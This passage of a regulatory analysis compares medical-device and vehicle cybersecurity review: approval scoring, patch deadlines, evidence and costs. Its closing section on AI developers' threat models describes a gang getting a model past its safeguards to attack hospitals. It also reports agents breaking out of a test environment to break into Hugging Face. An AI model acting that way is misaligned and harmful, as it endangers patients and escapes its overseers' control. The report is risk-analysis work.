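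The FDA has no such certificate to withdraw. It warned Abbott that it would hold back approvals, but this would have affected only the company's future products, whereas withdrawing a CSMS certificate can also affect models already in production.

### How Italy's scores work out

A checklist with eight items shows how Italy's scores of 2, 1 and 0 combine:

| Scores | Average | Vehicle type | CSMS |
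|---|---|---|---|
| Six 2s and two 1s | 1.75 | Pass | Pass |
| Five 2s and three 1s | 1.625 | Fail | One repeat audit |
| Four 2s and four 1s | 1.5 | Fail | One repeat audit |
| Three 2s and five 1s | 1.375 | Fail | Fail |
| Seven 2s and one 0 | 1.75 | Fail | Fail |

If no items score 0 and a share *s* of them score 1, the average is 2 − *s*. A vehicle type or a CSMS therefore passes if no more than 30% of its items score 1. If more than 30% but no more than 60% of a CSMS's items score 1, the ministry allows only one repeat audit, after the company has made corrections.

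The first and last lines of the table have the same average but opposite results. Changing the 0 to a 1 would raise the average to 1.875, a comfortable pass. The overall result can therefore depend on whether one assessor judges a risk assessment to be very weak or merely incomplete.

The ministry also gives every item the same weight. A manufacturer could score 1 for its risk assessment and 1 for its testing, earn 2 for everything else, and pass with 1.75. Under the rule about 0s, a manufacturer with no threat model would fail, but one with a mediocre threat model could still pass. The vehicle must also do well in the physical tests that the assessors repeat, which offers some protection if they choose the right attacks.

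### Choosing an authority

Because of mutual recognition, a manufacturer that expects a difficult review in Italy may be able to apply elsewhere. Carmakers also have ordinary reasons to deal with several authorities, such as language, waiting times and the location of their engineers, so applying abroad is not by itself suspicious.

Authorities must share their assessment methods with each other, and share them again whenever they change, which makes leniency easier to see. If one authority's written method accepted risk assessments with no attack paths, the others could object to it before examining any cars.

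The other authorities would have to act quickly, because the authority may grant its first approval as soon as their 14 days for comments are over. A written method also shows little about how strictly people apply it. Two authorities could both use Italy's scoring table, and one could give 2s much more readily than the other. The others would have to study the approvals to find this out.

The database for these uploads, called DETA, covers all the UN vehicle regulations. A report summarized by GlobalAutoRegs counts about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities, although 41 contact points had registered, some of which may have had nothing to upload. According to the report, changes for the Regulation 155 guidelines are planned for a new version of the software, due in early 2027. The approval counts show that authorities use the database, but not whether they read one another's cybersecurity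 approvals closely enough to disagree with them.

Authorities must also notify one another when they refuse a vehicle type, so a manufacturer cannot easily hide a refusal from the next authority it approaches. UNECE's text does not require them to do the same for a failed CSMS audit. A company that failed the audit in one country could apply in another, where the auditors might learn of the failure only if they asked. Italy's declaration about earlier applications and refusals may not cover failed audits, because it concerns vehicle types.

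### The dispute over a single authority

In 2026 the authorities and the industry disagreed about whether one country may approve a vehicle when another has issued the CSMS certificate. The question had come up in September 2025 at the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports that several delegations opposed automatic recognition of one another's certificates, while industry representatives described situations that might require it.

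The following May, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain proposed requiring an authority to refuse to approve a vehicle if a different authority had issued the manufacturer's certificate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), the rule was meant to let a single authority assess the company and its vehicles as a whole, and to make clear where the manufacturer has to report.

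OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, led the opposition. In June they proposed an alternative, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs. Under this proposal, the approving authority could ask the manufacturer for more information about a CSMS that another authority had certified, and could refuse to approve the vehicle if the answer was insufficient. The manufacturer would also have to report to every authority involved.

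They set out their objections more fully on 2 September, together with CLCCR, another industry association. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026), they argued that several authorities would have to approve the same management system, at considerable administrative cost, and that nobody had settled what would happen if one of the certificates was challenged. They wanted authorities to be able to agree among themselves to use an existing certificate. An April comment to the UN task force, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, had noted that ISO's general standards for quality and environmental management carry no such restriction.

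A carmaker that used three authorities, each working to Italy's timetable, could face up to 63 days of audit work on the same processes, instead of 21 for a single audit. The authorities might also reach different conclusions, which would be awkward for the manufacturer but would at least reveal that they were applying different standards.

The authorities have the better argument about review quality. Italy's vehicle assessors rely heavily on the earlier audit of the company. If another country did that audit, the assessors would not know what the company's engineers said in interviews or which answers sounded rehearsed. The industry's proposal would give them more documents but would not let them hear those answers. Withdrawal is also simpler when one authority handles both the certificate and the approvals. Under the current text, the authority that issued a certificate has to withdraw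 it, but this may affect approvals that another country granted.

The task force did not reach a consensus on 3 September. The working party still adopted an amended version of the proposal at its 14–18 September session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). The amended version appears to keep the core requirement. According to guidance from the same session, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the certificate and the approval must come from the same authority only within one manufacturer's own type approval. A company that converts another maker's van could therefore get its own certificate and approval from a different authority. The change is not yet law, and the bodies that adopt UN vehicle regulations are due to vote on it in March 2027.

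If approved, the amendment would stop a company from getting its certificate in a lenient country and its vehicle approval in another, but the company could still apply for both in the lenient one. The main defenses against that would still be the duty to share methods and the willingness of other authorities to object.

### Cars that left the market in 2024

The public rarely sees a refusal. The FDA discloses which devices it clears but not which it finds not substantially equivalent, and vehicle authorities send their refusal notices to one another. The most visible effect of Regulation 155 has been that carmakers chose to stop selling some models.

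Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of its 718 sports car in the EU in 2024, when the regulation began to apply to existing types. Both had older electronics, and Porsche decided against re-engineering them to comply. It kept the low-volume RS versions of the 718 on sale because small production runs had a later deadline. It also continued to sell the ordinary versions in other markets, including the United States.

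These withdrawals do not show that an authority found the cars insecure. Even with the regulation's allowance for older types, Porsche may have concluded that producing the evidence and fixing any problems found in the analysis would cost more than the remaining sales were worth. An electric Macan was also ready to replace the petrol one.

The deadline still forced carmakers to decide whether to keep selling old models, without a reviewer having to make that decision. To keep an old model on sale, a carmaker needed a risk assessment for it, and some models were not worth the work. Drivers benefit only when they buy new cars. A petrol Macan sold in 2023, for example, still has the same electronics and may stay on the road for another fifteen years.

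## Keeping the threat model current after approval

A threat model describes a product at the time of submission, but attackers keep learning afterward. As the telematics example showed, one published exploit can turn a very hard attack into an easy one. A supplier may also stop fixing a software component, such as a Bluetooth library, while pumps that contain it have years of service left. FDA therefore asks device makers to explain in the submission how they would update or replace such a component. One precaution is to have an independent party hold a copy of the source code, so that the device maker can repair the component if the supplier stops.

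Products of the same model can also end up running different software. If 200 of a hospital's 300 pumps get an update, the hospital has two groups of pumps with different weaknesses. The FDA recommends assessing each new vulnerability against every version still in use, including models no longer on sale. A threat model that covers only the newest software is little help with that assessment.

### What section 524B requires after sale

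The maker of a cyber device must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time". The FDA wants the plan to name the people responsible, the sources they watch and how often they check them. The plan should also cover periodic security testing and how long the company needs to develop a patch and deliver it to devices in use. Its disclosure procedures can cover both flaws the company finds and flaws outsiders report.

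The statute then requires companies to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible", outside that cycle. It doesn't set a number of days for either. The company chooses the length of its regular cycle and justifies it in the plan, mainly by the risk. For example, a company might justify a longer cycle for a connected thermometer than for a surgical robot.

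The wording is confusing because the FDA says a "known unacceptable" vulnerability may present only a controlled risk, which the agency defines as acceptable. In practice, the company has to decide whether the vulnerability could cause an uncontrolled risk.

A current threat model makes that decision much easier. Suppose a flaw lets anyone nearby send an insulin pump messages that appear to come from the patient's glucose sensor. If the threat model shows that the pump also checks a cryptographic code on every reading, the pump will reject the forgeries, and the fix can probably wait for the regular cycle. If the pump relies on the Bluetooth connection alone, a forged reading could cause an overdose, and the patch is urgent. Without a current threat model, the flaw would already be public by the time engineers started working out how the pump treats each message.

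### When the manufacturer must report a fix

A separate federal rule, 21 CFR part 806, requires device makers to report certain corrections and removals promptly. FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) explains how the rule applies to security flaws.

If the risk is controlled, the FDA generally treats a patch as an enhancement that needs no report under part 806. In one FDA example, malware infects a blood gas analyzer but does not alter the data. The manufacturer rates the risk as controlled, tells users how to remove the malware and strengthens the device, all without filing a part 806 report. Makers of devices with premarket approval still list such changes in their annual reports.

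If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer must report the vulnerability. But the FDA does not intend to enforce this requirement if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells customers and users, identifies interim protective measures and plans a fix.
- Within 60 days, it fixes the vulnerability, validates the change and distributes the fix, bringing the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
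- It actively participates in an information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO), a body through which companies exchange news of threats, and gives the ISAO its notices to customers.

The notice to customers must describe the vulnerability, its likely impact and any interim measures. The company must also say in the notice that it is working to reduce the risk as quickly as it can and will announce when a fix is available.

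The 30- and 60-day deadlines are outer limits, and the FDA expects companies to act sooner if they can. Meeting the deadlines also excuses a company only from reporting. If the maker of a cyber device had a tested patch for a critical flaw on day 10 but didn't release it until day 59, it might avoid the report and still breach section 524B, which could bring the sanctions described in the previous section.

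The exemption gives companies a good reason to move quickly and to warn competitors that use the same component. But it also means the FDA may receive no formal report about a flaw that could have killed someone, if the company fixed it in time.

Sixty days can be a very short time to fix a medical device. Abbott finished releasing new software for its Merlin@home monitor 137 days after the date of the outside security report that prompted it. The FDA published the 60-day condition only near the end of that period, so Abbott did not miss a deadline that applied at the time. But the agency's warning letter faulted the company for not confirming that the fix worked, and a company that rushes to meet the 60-day limit could make the same mistake.

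The guidance allows an interim measure to become the long-term solution if it makes the risk acceptable. The FDA calls these measures compensating controls, which are protections outside the device's design that the user puts in place. For example, a hospital might block network access to a device that works safely without it.

FDA still listed the 2016 guidance as final in July 2026, and the February 2026 premarket guidance refers manufacturers to it for examples of controlled and uncontrolled risk. The 2016 guidance cites a version of the quality rule that FDA replaced in 2026, so FDA added a notice at the front telling manufacturers to check the current rule.

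### Measuring how well patching works

FDA recommends that manufacturers track at least three measures, or others that provide equivalent information:

- the percentage of identified vulnerabilities that the company has updated or patched
- the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it
- the time from a patch becoming available to its installation on all devices in use, as far as the company knows

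Manufacturers should include the figures in premarket submissions and in annual reports for devices with premarket approval. A company with no earlier product may have no figures yet, but it should plan to collect them.

A reviewer should read the first measure with care, because a company that barely looks for vulnerabilities can easily patch all the ones it finds. The averages the FDA asks for can also hide slow patches for the most serious vulnerabilities. If a company patches nine trivial vulnerabilities in 10 days each and a critical one in 200 days, its average is 29 days. A reviewer could ask for separate figures for vulnerabilities with uncontrolled risk.

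The last measure matters most to patients, because a patch doesn't protect them until someone installs it. It is also the hardest for a manufacturer to control, since a hospital may delay an update until it can spare the pumps. If installation usually takes six months, the threat model should treat the old version as still in use for at least that long.

### What vehicle manufacturers must do each year

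Under UNECE Regulation 155, a manufacturer must keep its risk assessment current to hold a CSMS certificate. It must also have processes for checking whether its security measures still work against new threats. The manufacturer must continually monitor its cars, including those customers have already registered, and be able to detect attacks by analyzing vehicle data and logs. In doing so, it must respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly over consent.

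Logs can reveal attacks that nobody has published, such as a series of failed attempts to install software through the diagnostic port. But a car has limited storage. Italy's transport ministry, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, accepts a circular buffer, which overwrites its oldest entries when full. An assessor should ask how many days of entries the buffer holds and whether the car sends important ones to the manufacturer before overwriting them.

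Under the ministry's checklist, a manufacturer fails the requirement to keep its assessment current only if it has no process that requires updates. To satisfy the requirement fully, it should reassess risks after significant events, such as the replacement of a system or a change in the threat. The checklist is stricter about monitoring. A manufacturer fails if it has no source of threat intelligence, has no monitoring staff, does not prioritize security alerts or applies updates late.

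The manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority or technical service at least once a year, or more often "if relevant". In the report, it must cover new attacks, confirm that its vehicles' mitigations still work and describe any additional actions. The authority or technical service must verify the information and, if necessary, require the manufacturer to fix measures that no longer work.

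If the report or the manufacturer's response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate. A missing report would presumably count as inadequate, but withdrawal is a severe penalty for a late report, so an authority would probably demand the report first. A report that contains only the claim that all mitigations remain effective deserves more suspicion than a late one. The assessor could test that claim by asking how the manufacturer dealt with a flaw that researchers published during the year.

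The manufacturer must apply to renew its three-year certificate early enough for the authority to finish its assessment before the certificate expires. In Italy, renewal requires repeating the whole audit, in addition to the surveillance audits held at least every twelve months. The FDA has no comparable schedule for reviewing 510(k) devices again, so it may not see a device's threat model until the manufacturer makes a change that requires a new submission.

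### One Bluetooth flaw in a pump and a car

Suppose that on 2 November 2026 a supplier announces a flaw in its Bluetooth software that lets anyone within radio range bypass pairing, the step that establishes trust between two devices. An insulin pump uses the software to receive readings from a glucose sensor, and a car uses it to let the owner's phone unlock the doors. Both manufacturers learn of the flaw that day.

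The pump's maker searches its software bills of materials and finds the component in two versions of the pump. Version 3 checks a cryptographic code on each reading, a type of additional protection the FDA recommends considering in case someone finds a flaw in Bluetooth itself. An attacker can therefore interrupt the readings but not forge them. If the readings are interrupted, the pump sounds an alarm and returns to a safe basic dose. The maker rates the risk as controlled and schedules a patch for the next regular cycle.

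Version 2 relies on pairing alone, so a forged reading could cause an overdose. The maker rates this risk as uncontrolled. The table shows the latest dates on which the maker could act and still be exempt from reporting to the FDA, beside a possible schedule for the car. The car's 10-day and 45-day limits are invented, because Regulation 155 requires only a "reasonable timeframe". The Italian ministry expects each manufacturer to set deadlines based on how serious the risk is and to justify them.

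| Date | Pump, version 2 | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | The maker learns of the flaw and looks for affected versions | The maker's monitoring team learns of the flaw and looks for affected models |
| 12 November | – | Engineers finish rating the risk, within the company's 10-day limit |
| 2 December | Last day to warn customers and users, identify interim measures and plan a fix | – |
| 17 December | – | The update is ready, within the company's 45-day limit |
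| 1 January 2027 | Last day to distribute a validated fix | – |
| 1 October 2027 | – | The next annual report is due, a year after the last one |

The pump's maker must also send its ISAO a copy of the notice it gives customers. If it misses either deadline, or learns that the flaw has seriously injured someone, it must report to the FDA under part 806. Separate rules govern reports of deaths and serious injuries.

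As an interim measure, patients could switch off automatic dosing and enter readings by hand, but some might then make dangerous mistakes. The FDA says that a control should not introduce more risk than the original vulnerability.

The permanent fix could take longer than the 60 days allowed if it needs FDA review. The FDA usually doesn't need to review routine security patches before release, but adding version 3's cryptographic check to version 2 would change how the pump authenticates data, which may require a new 510(k). The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days. If the supplier's patch alone makes the risk acceptable, the maker could distribute it first and add the check later.

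The car's maker has no fixed date for telling the authority about the flaw. Unless the maker considers an earlier report relevant, the authority may first hear of the flaw eleven months later. If the update affected the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance or the approval documents, the maker would have to notify the authority, which would then hear sooner. UNECE's text does not require the maker to warn owners, although other laws may.

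Each manufacturer then has to correct its threat model:

- For version 2 of the pump, the assumption that pairing proves a message's source is false. The maker raises the exploitability rating for forged readings, adds the new control, tests it and rates the residual risk again.
- For version 3, the same threat now depends on one working control instead of two. The overall rating may stay the same, but the entry should record the lost protection until the patch arrives.
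- For the car, engineers add an attack path through the phone key and raise its feasibility rating. They review the Annex 5 entries on remote keys and software bugs, and check whether an attacker could go from the Bluetooth unit through the gateway to the brakes.

All three entries should also record the corrected version of the Bluetooth software, and the old entries should remain as long as anyone uses the old version.

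### Products sold before the rules applied

Section 524B does not require a maker to plan for vulnerabilities or issue patches for a device if the FDA authorized it before the section took effect and the maker has filed no relevant submission since. But the FDA also applies its 2016 guidance to "legacy devices", meaning those already on the market or in use, so the reporting rule and the conditions for exemption cover both old and new devices.

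An old device may have no threat model, so when someone reports a flaw, the maker has to work out what the device connects to and what controls it has before judging the risk. The maker would do better to write a short threat model in advance, starting with the connections that could harm the most patients.

Some old devices cannot accept patches or no longer have their maker's support. A hospital may be able to isolate such a device from its network. FDA wants manufacturers to have a process for transferring the risk when support ends, and to explain that process to users beforehand and warn them that the risk is likely to grow.

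For vehicle types first approved before 1 July 2024, the regulation's allowance covers only the development phase. The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili states that the production and post-production phases must comply fully with the certified CSMS. The manufacturer therefore has to monitor the type until the last car is off the road. Its plan for ending support may include disconnecting functions that the car does not legally need, such as the phone key.

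Models that left the market before they needed approval, such as the petrol Macan in the EU, are probably outside these duties. The ministry applies the monitoring requirement to registered vehicles within the scope of the manufacturer's CSMS, which may not include a model that never needed approval. A manufacturer could still choose to monitor these cars, and has good reason to if they share components with its current models.

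## Evidence on whether the review improves security

This work takes engineers' and reviewers' time, and it is worthwhile only if it makes products harder to attack. The best evidence would be a study showing that reviewed products had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities than similar unreviewed products. Faster patches and design changes that manufacturers made because a reviewer objected would also be evidence.

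Counting published flaws can be a misleading way to measure security. Both regimes push manufacturers to look for flaws, and section 524B also requires procedures for disclosing them, so the count may rise while security improves. A new product can also look safer than an old one because researchers have had less time to study it. A fair comparison would follow new and old products for the same length of time after sale and record how serious each flaw was.

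### What the device studies measured

The largest count mostly covers devices bought before section 524B took effect in March 2023. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* (Bracciale, Loreti and Bianchi, 2023) searched 92 million public purchase records from 36 countries for devices with a US government security alert. It matched 14,478 purchases by 1,241 health facilities to 150 known vulnerabilities (661 in the abstract). About 20% of the matches involved a critical vulnerability, compared with 9.8% of vulnerabilities overall. Selection may explain part of this gap, since the government may be more likely to issue alerts about serious flaws.

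The most useful finding is that a flaw became public, on average, 3.2 years after a facility bought the device. If a hospital bought a newly reviewed pump in January 2024, a typical flaw would become public around March 2027. It is therefore too early to judge most devices reviewed under section 524B by their published flaws.

The kinds of flaw may be more informative than the total number. Bracciale and colleagues found that the most common weakness was passwords written permanently into the software. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) also lists poor handling of passwords and authentication among the most common flaws in government advisories. A threat model that describes how each connection authenticates its users should expose such flaws, so they should be among the first to become rarer if the FDA's review works.

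The FDA has issued too few safety alerts about cybersecurity to show whether section 524B improved security. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) lists all 18 issued between June 2013 and January 2025. Seventeen came before section 524B took effect, and one came in the 22 months after. At the earlier rate of about 1.7 a year, we would expect about three alerts in those 22 months. If alerts arrive at random, there is roughly a 17% chance of seeing one or none even if nothing has changed. The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the number of vulnerable devices, because some alerts, such as the one about the Log4j software library, covered a component found in many products.

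Public summaries of FDA decisions contain even less about security. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries for all 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorized in 2024 and reports that 91, or 54%, mentioned cybersecurity. It gives no comparable figure for the years before 2023. Whether a summary mentions cybersecurity is also not a reliable sign of how good the threat model is.

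In *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined how well agencies coordinate on device security. GAO interviewed 25 organizations, including hospitals, patient groups and manufacturers. Of the 19 non-manufacturers, 14 had difficulty getting federal help with vulnerabilities. GAO did not test whether premarket review makes devices safer.

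GAO reports that, according to the US health department, data on hospital incidents do not show that attackers commonly get in through medical devices. Even a large improvement in device security might therefore barely change the number of attacks on hospitals. The main benefit of review could be preventing a rare disaster, such as an attack on every pump in a hospital, and a few years without one would not show whether review had prevented it.

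According to an FBI notice that GAO also cites, 53% of connected medical devices and similar equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022. Researchers could repeat that survey, but they should expect the share to fall slowly. Erik Decker, a hospital security chief, estimated at an April 2025 hearing that replacing old devices would take five to ten years (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats*, 2025). If hospitals replaced a tenth of their equipment each year, and none of the new equipment had a critical flaw, the share would still be about 37% after three years.

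Decker also said that a patch can take 30 to 60 days to reach a medical device, compared with three days for an ordinary hospital computer system. He gave no earlier figure, so his figures don't show whether patching has become faster. The FDA is better placed to find out because it asks manufacturers to include their patching times in submissions.

The evidence that reviews change device designs is mostly testimony. Michelle Jump, who runs the security firm MedSec, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the FDA's demands for threat modeling and penetration testing force manufacturers to examine their devices critically. Jump has firsthand experience of this work, but her firm sells help with it. The Inspector General's 2018 study does not establish that reviews changed designs either.

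### Flaws in connected cars

A flaw in an approved car would not prove that Regulation 155 had failed, because no review catches everything. Learning from a flaw would require knowing whether an authority had approved that type of vehicle and whether the flaw was in something the authority had assessed. Both are hard to establish, even for well-publicized flaws.

Curry's *Hacking Kia* reports that in June 2024 he and other researchers found they could control key functions of a Kia in about 30 seconds, knowing only its license plate. According to the motoring site AutoUA, they registered as a dealer to get into Kia's dealer portal, then made themselves the car's main account holder. SC Media's *Researchers hacked Kia cars armed with only license plate numbers* reports that they could track the car, unlock it and start its engine, and that there was no known criminal use of the flaw. Kia introduced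 a fix in mid-August, according to SoS-VO's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking*.

It is unclear whether the affected cars had approval under Regulation 155. They included the EV6 and the Niro, which Kia also sells in Europe, but the European versions may have used a different portal. The researchers also found the flaw almost four weeks before the EU began applying the regulation to existing vehicle types.

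If the cars did have approval, Kia's risk assessment should have covered the dealer website as an external system. But the authority tests the vehicle, so an assessor could approve the car without logging in to the website.

Subaru had a similar flaw in a web panel for its employees. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, covered it in 2025. *A vulnerability in Subaru Starlink allows remote hacking of vehicles* reports that researchers could reset employees' passwords without authentication and then take control of cars. The flaw affected customers in the United States and Canada, which do not apply Regulation 155, so the case is not evidence about approved vehicles. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of learning about it, while Kia took about two months. Two cases are too few to compare the regimes, but Subaru's response shows that a carmaker can act quickly without the regulation.

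A car's own modem is part of the assessed vehicle. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) describes weaknesses in how Teslas connect to the mobile phone network, which carries software updates and calls for emergency assistance. An attacker would have to be close to the car and overpower the signal from a real base station. The researchers argue that their findings bear on compliance with Regulation 155, but they note that Tesla's hardware and software may vary between markets. A European Tesla with type approval might not have had the same weaknesses.

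Approval authorities could settle these questions from their own records. They know which types they approved, and either they or the manufacturer should still have the risk assessment.

### What the review costs

Almarie and colleagues found that the median time from submission to FDA decision in 2024 was 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request. Those figures cover the whole review, with an unknown share spent on cybersecurity, and appear to include the time manufacturers took to answer questions. They leave out the months of engineering before a submission, which may be the larger burden.

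Some of the work continues for as long as a device is in use. *CVE-LLM* (2024) warns that checking every new software vulnerability by hand can overwhelm a manufacturer with many products. A device may stay in use for up to 20 years, and the engineers who understood it may leave before then. The paper proposes software to automate these checks, so its researchers have a reason to stress the burden, but the number of checks can be large. A company with 50 products that each contain 200 outside components has 10,000 product-component combinations to monitor.

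Small companies probably pay more per product. A company that makes a single pump and a company with 50 products both need someone who can write a threat model, but the smaller company has only one product to cover the salary. Reliable cost figures are scarce, and the people who testify about costs often represent larger companies. Jump said that MedSec's clients account for over 70% of the global market by revenue, so her experience probably has little bearing on a start-up with ten employees.

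Hospitals may also bear some of the cost. Organizations told GAO that vendors may charge extra for protections such as encryption or antivirus software. The hospitals among these organizations would benefit from lower prices, but the charges could also affect safety, because a hospital that cannot afford a protection may go without it.

### Who is left to do the reviewing

The FDA had few security specialists even before its recent staff cuts. Kevin Fu, a former acting director of medical device security at the FDA's device centre, told the House committee that the team was a "skeleton crew" when he worked there. He also described a group of specially trained staff who helped reviewers treat cybersecurity consistently. Fu now runs a research centre whose members include device manufacturers, which benefit from predictable reviews.

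In February 2025 the administration dismissed hundreds of recent hires at the device centre, though it soon offered many of them their jobs back. The head of the trade association AdvaMed pointed out that industry fees had paid for new experts in fields such as cybersecurity and AI (RAPS, 2025). Another round on 1 April cut about 200 people from the centre, according to *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers* (Bossetta and Orr, 2025). The article reports that reviewers were spared, but the cuts may still have included specialists who advise them.

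Lawyers quoted in *Experts* (Eglovitch, 2025) predicted that reviews would slow down and the FDA would miss its targets. The trade site MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that the FDA as a whole lost about 21% of its workforce between September 2024 and January 2026. But the device centre said it was still on course to meet its review targets, and it authorized about as many new devices in 2025 as in 2024.

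An overworked reviewer could well meet a deadline by checking less, and it is easy to overlook a threat that is missing from a threat model. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that his clients were receiving less detailed deficiency letters and lacked the information they needed to respond. Another said that new reviewers had reversed their predecessors' positions partway through a review. Both lawyers represent applicants, and neither was talking about cybersecurity in particular. A former official at the centre said that training a new reviewer takes two to three years, so replacing experienced staff will be slow.

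For vehicles, the number of technical service staff who can find an attack that the manufacturer missed matters more than the number of technical services. Italy does not require experience attacking real systems, even for its cybersecurity experts. Other countries could set stricter requirements, but a shortage of qualified people would make that expensive.

### Do manufacturers write threat models just to pass?

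The critics' best argument is that a manufacturer needs approval by a certain date, and improving a document is usually cheaper than redesigning a product. The company may therefore hire a consultant who knows what reviewers look for, copy the expected headings and link every threat to a control, so that the reviewer sees a complete table even though the product hasn't changed.

Annex 5 of Regulation 155 makes it easier for a manufacturer to list mitigations without working out how each attack would happen, because many of its threats have the same mitigation. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of an attacker who impersonates a sender and one who takes over an existing session. The listed mitigation for both is to verify messages, so a manufacturer could paste the same sentence beside each threat.

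The level of detail in a threat analysis also matters. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* contrasts an analysis of the whole vehicle with one of a single function, which has to consider the exact software version, the chip and the debug interface. An analysis without those details can look finished even though it cannot reveal a flaw in a particular software version. Testing might expose the omission, but *Using Cyber Digital Twins for Automated Automotive Cybersecurity Testing* (2021) points out that neither Regulation 155 nor ISO/SAE 21434 specifies in much detail how to test.

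Even a document written for a regulator can expose a gap. An engineer who has to name a test for every control will notice when a control has none. Research on attack trees supports this, because it turns security advice into rules that software can check against a model of the system. One rule flags any outside software component that cannot receive updates. Written records also let a regulator catch a company that ignores its own findings, as the FDA did when it compared Abbott's risk ratings with an outside report.

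Both accounts are plausible, and each probably describes some companies. The following data would help show which is more common:

| Data | If manufacturers mostly write to pass | If the review improves security |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to deficiency letters | New text and diagrams for an unchanged product | New or stronger controls in many products |
| Threat models of products in which someone later found a flaw | The attack is often missing, or its control was never tested | The attack is usually there, and a tested control limited the harm |
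| Attacks by independent testers on a random sample of products | Reviewed products are as easy to break into as older ones | Reviewed products take longer to break into |
| Time from finding a serious flaw to installing the patch | No change | Shorter than before |

The FDA could start on the first two rows with files it already has, and it could publish totals without revealing trade secrets. The third row would need money and a laboratory. Fu told the House committee that the United States has no large independent facility for testing the security of medical devices in a realistic hospital setting.

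The sample would also have to be large. Suppose testers could break into 10% of older devices within a week, and review cut this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, they would need about 435 devices in each group. All 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 would be too few.

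## The threat models AI developers must now show regulators

People can use a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for many kinds of task. Its threat model describes who could be harmed, the steps leading to the harm, and the capability that would make those steps possible. It also states whether a person would cause the harm by misusing the model or the model would cause it by acting on its own. The maker of an infusion pump asks how an attacker could use the pump to harm a patient. An AI developer also worries about attackers, who might steal its model, but most of its threat model concerns what a working model could do to people who may never have used it.

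The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their legal duties, calls this work "systemic risk modelling". The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in a copy hosted by the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defines the term as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. The chapter says this is often called threat modelling, but it avoids that phrase because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

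### From a capability to a harm

Suppose a developer's new model is good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. One chain in its threat model might run as follows:

| Step | What would have to happen | What the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A criminal gang with modest skills gets the model to help, although the developer trained it to refuse | How often testers get past the safeguards |
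| Discovery | The model finds an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals use | How well it finds flaws in test programs |
| Intrusion | The model exploits the flaw and works its way through a hospital's network | How far it gets in a simulated network |
| Scale | The gang runs many copies against hundreds of hospitals | Whether monitoring would detect this pattern of use |
| Harm | Hospitals lose their systems and turn away urgent cases | What happened in past ransomware attacks |

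The gang could probably manage the last two steps with tools it already has. It needs the model for discovery and intrusion, so the developer would base its capability threshold on those steps. If the model can't get through the simulated network, the developer can argue that the attack would fail at that point and that ordinary safeguards are enough. Once the model can get through, the developer has to argue instead that it can keep the gang out and notice the attack early.

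The argument assumes that the testers got the best performance out of the model, that the simulated network is about as hard to attack as a real hospital's, and that the gang won't connect the model to better tools than the testers had. A reviewer should expect to see these assumptions written down, since any of them could be wrong.

The chain is different if the model acts without a criminal's help. An agent, which is a model that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps, might break out of its test environment to help it finish the task. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) describes such a case from the summer of 2026, in which more than 700 agents running on OpenAI's models worked together during testing to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This chain has no access step, so checks on customers are useless,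 and safety depends on the test environment and on whether staff are watching it.

### How developers set thresholds

Developers usually describe their general method in a safety framework and publish the test results for each major model in a system card. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarised Anthropic's method as of November 2025. The company first mapped catastrophic scenarios, including the actors, attack pathways and harms, to judge whether a model was approaching a capability threshold fixed in advance. It then mapped how an adversary could misuse the model once it was on sale, to design safeguards. It worked on security separately.

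METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published sample documents for developers to adapt. In an older template, a model reaches the unacceptable tier for cyber offence if it can autonomously carry out cyberattacks of a given sophistication, where "unacceptable" means unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The developer sets the tier based on its threat modeling, its test results, the scale and probability of the harm, and a safety margin for uncertainty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on California's law, so a company could use much of the same text for both.

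The developer chooses the scenarios, the threshold and the tests, so a route to harm it overlooks may go untested. The same is true of medical devices and road vehicles.

### What the EU requires

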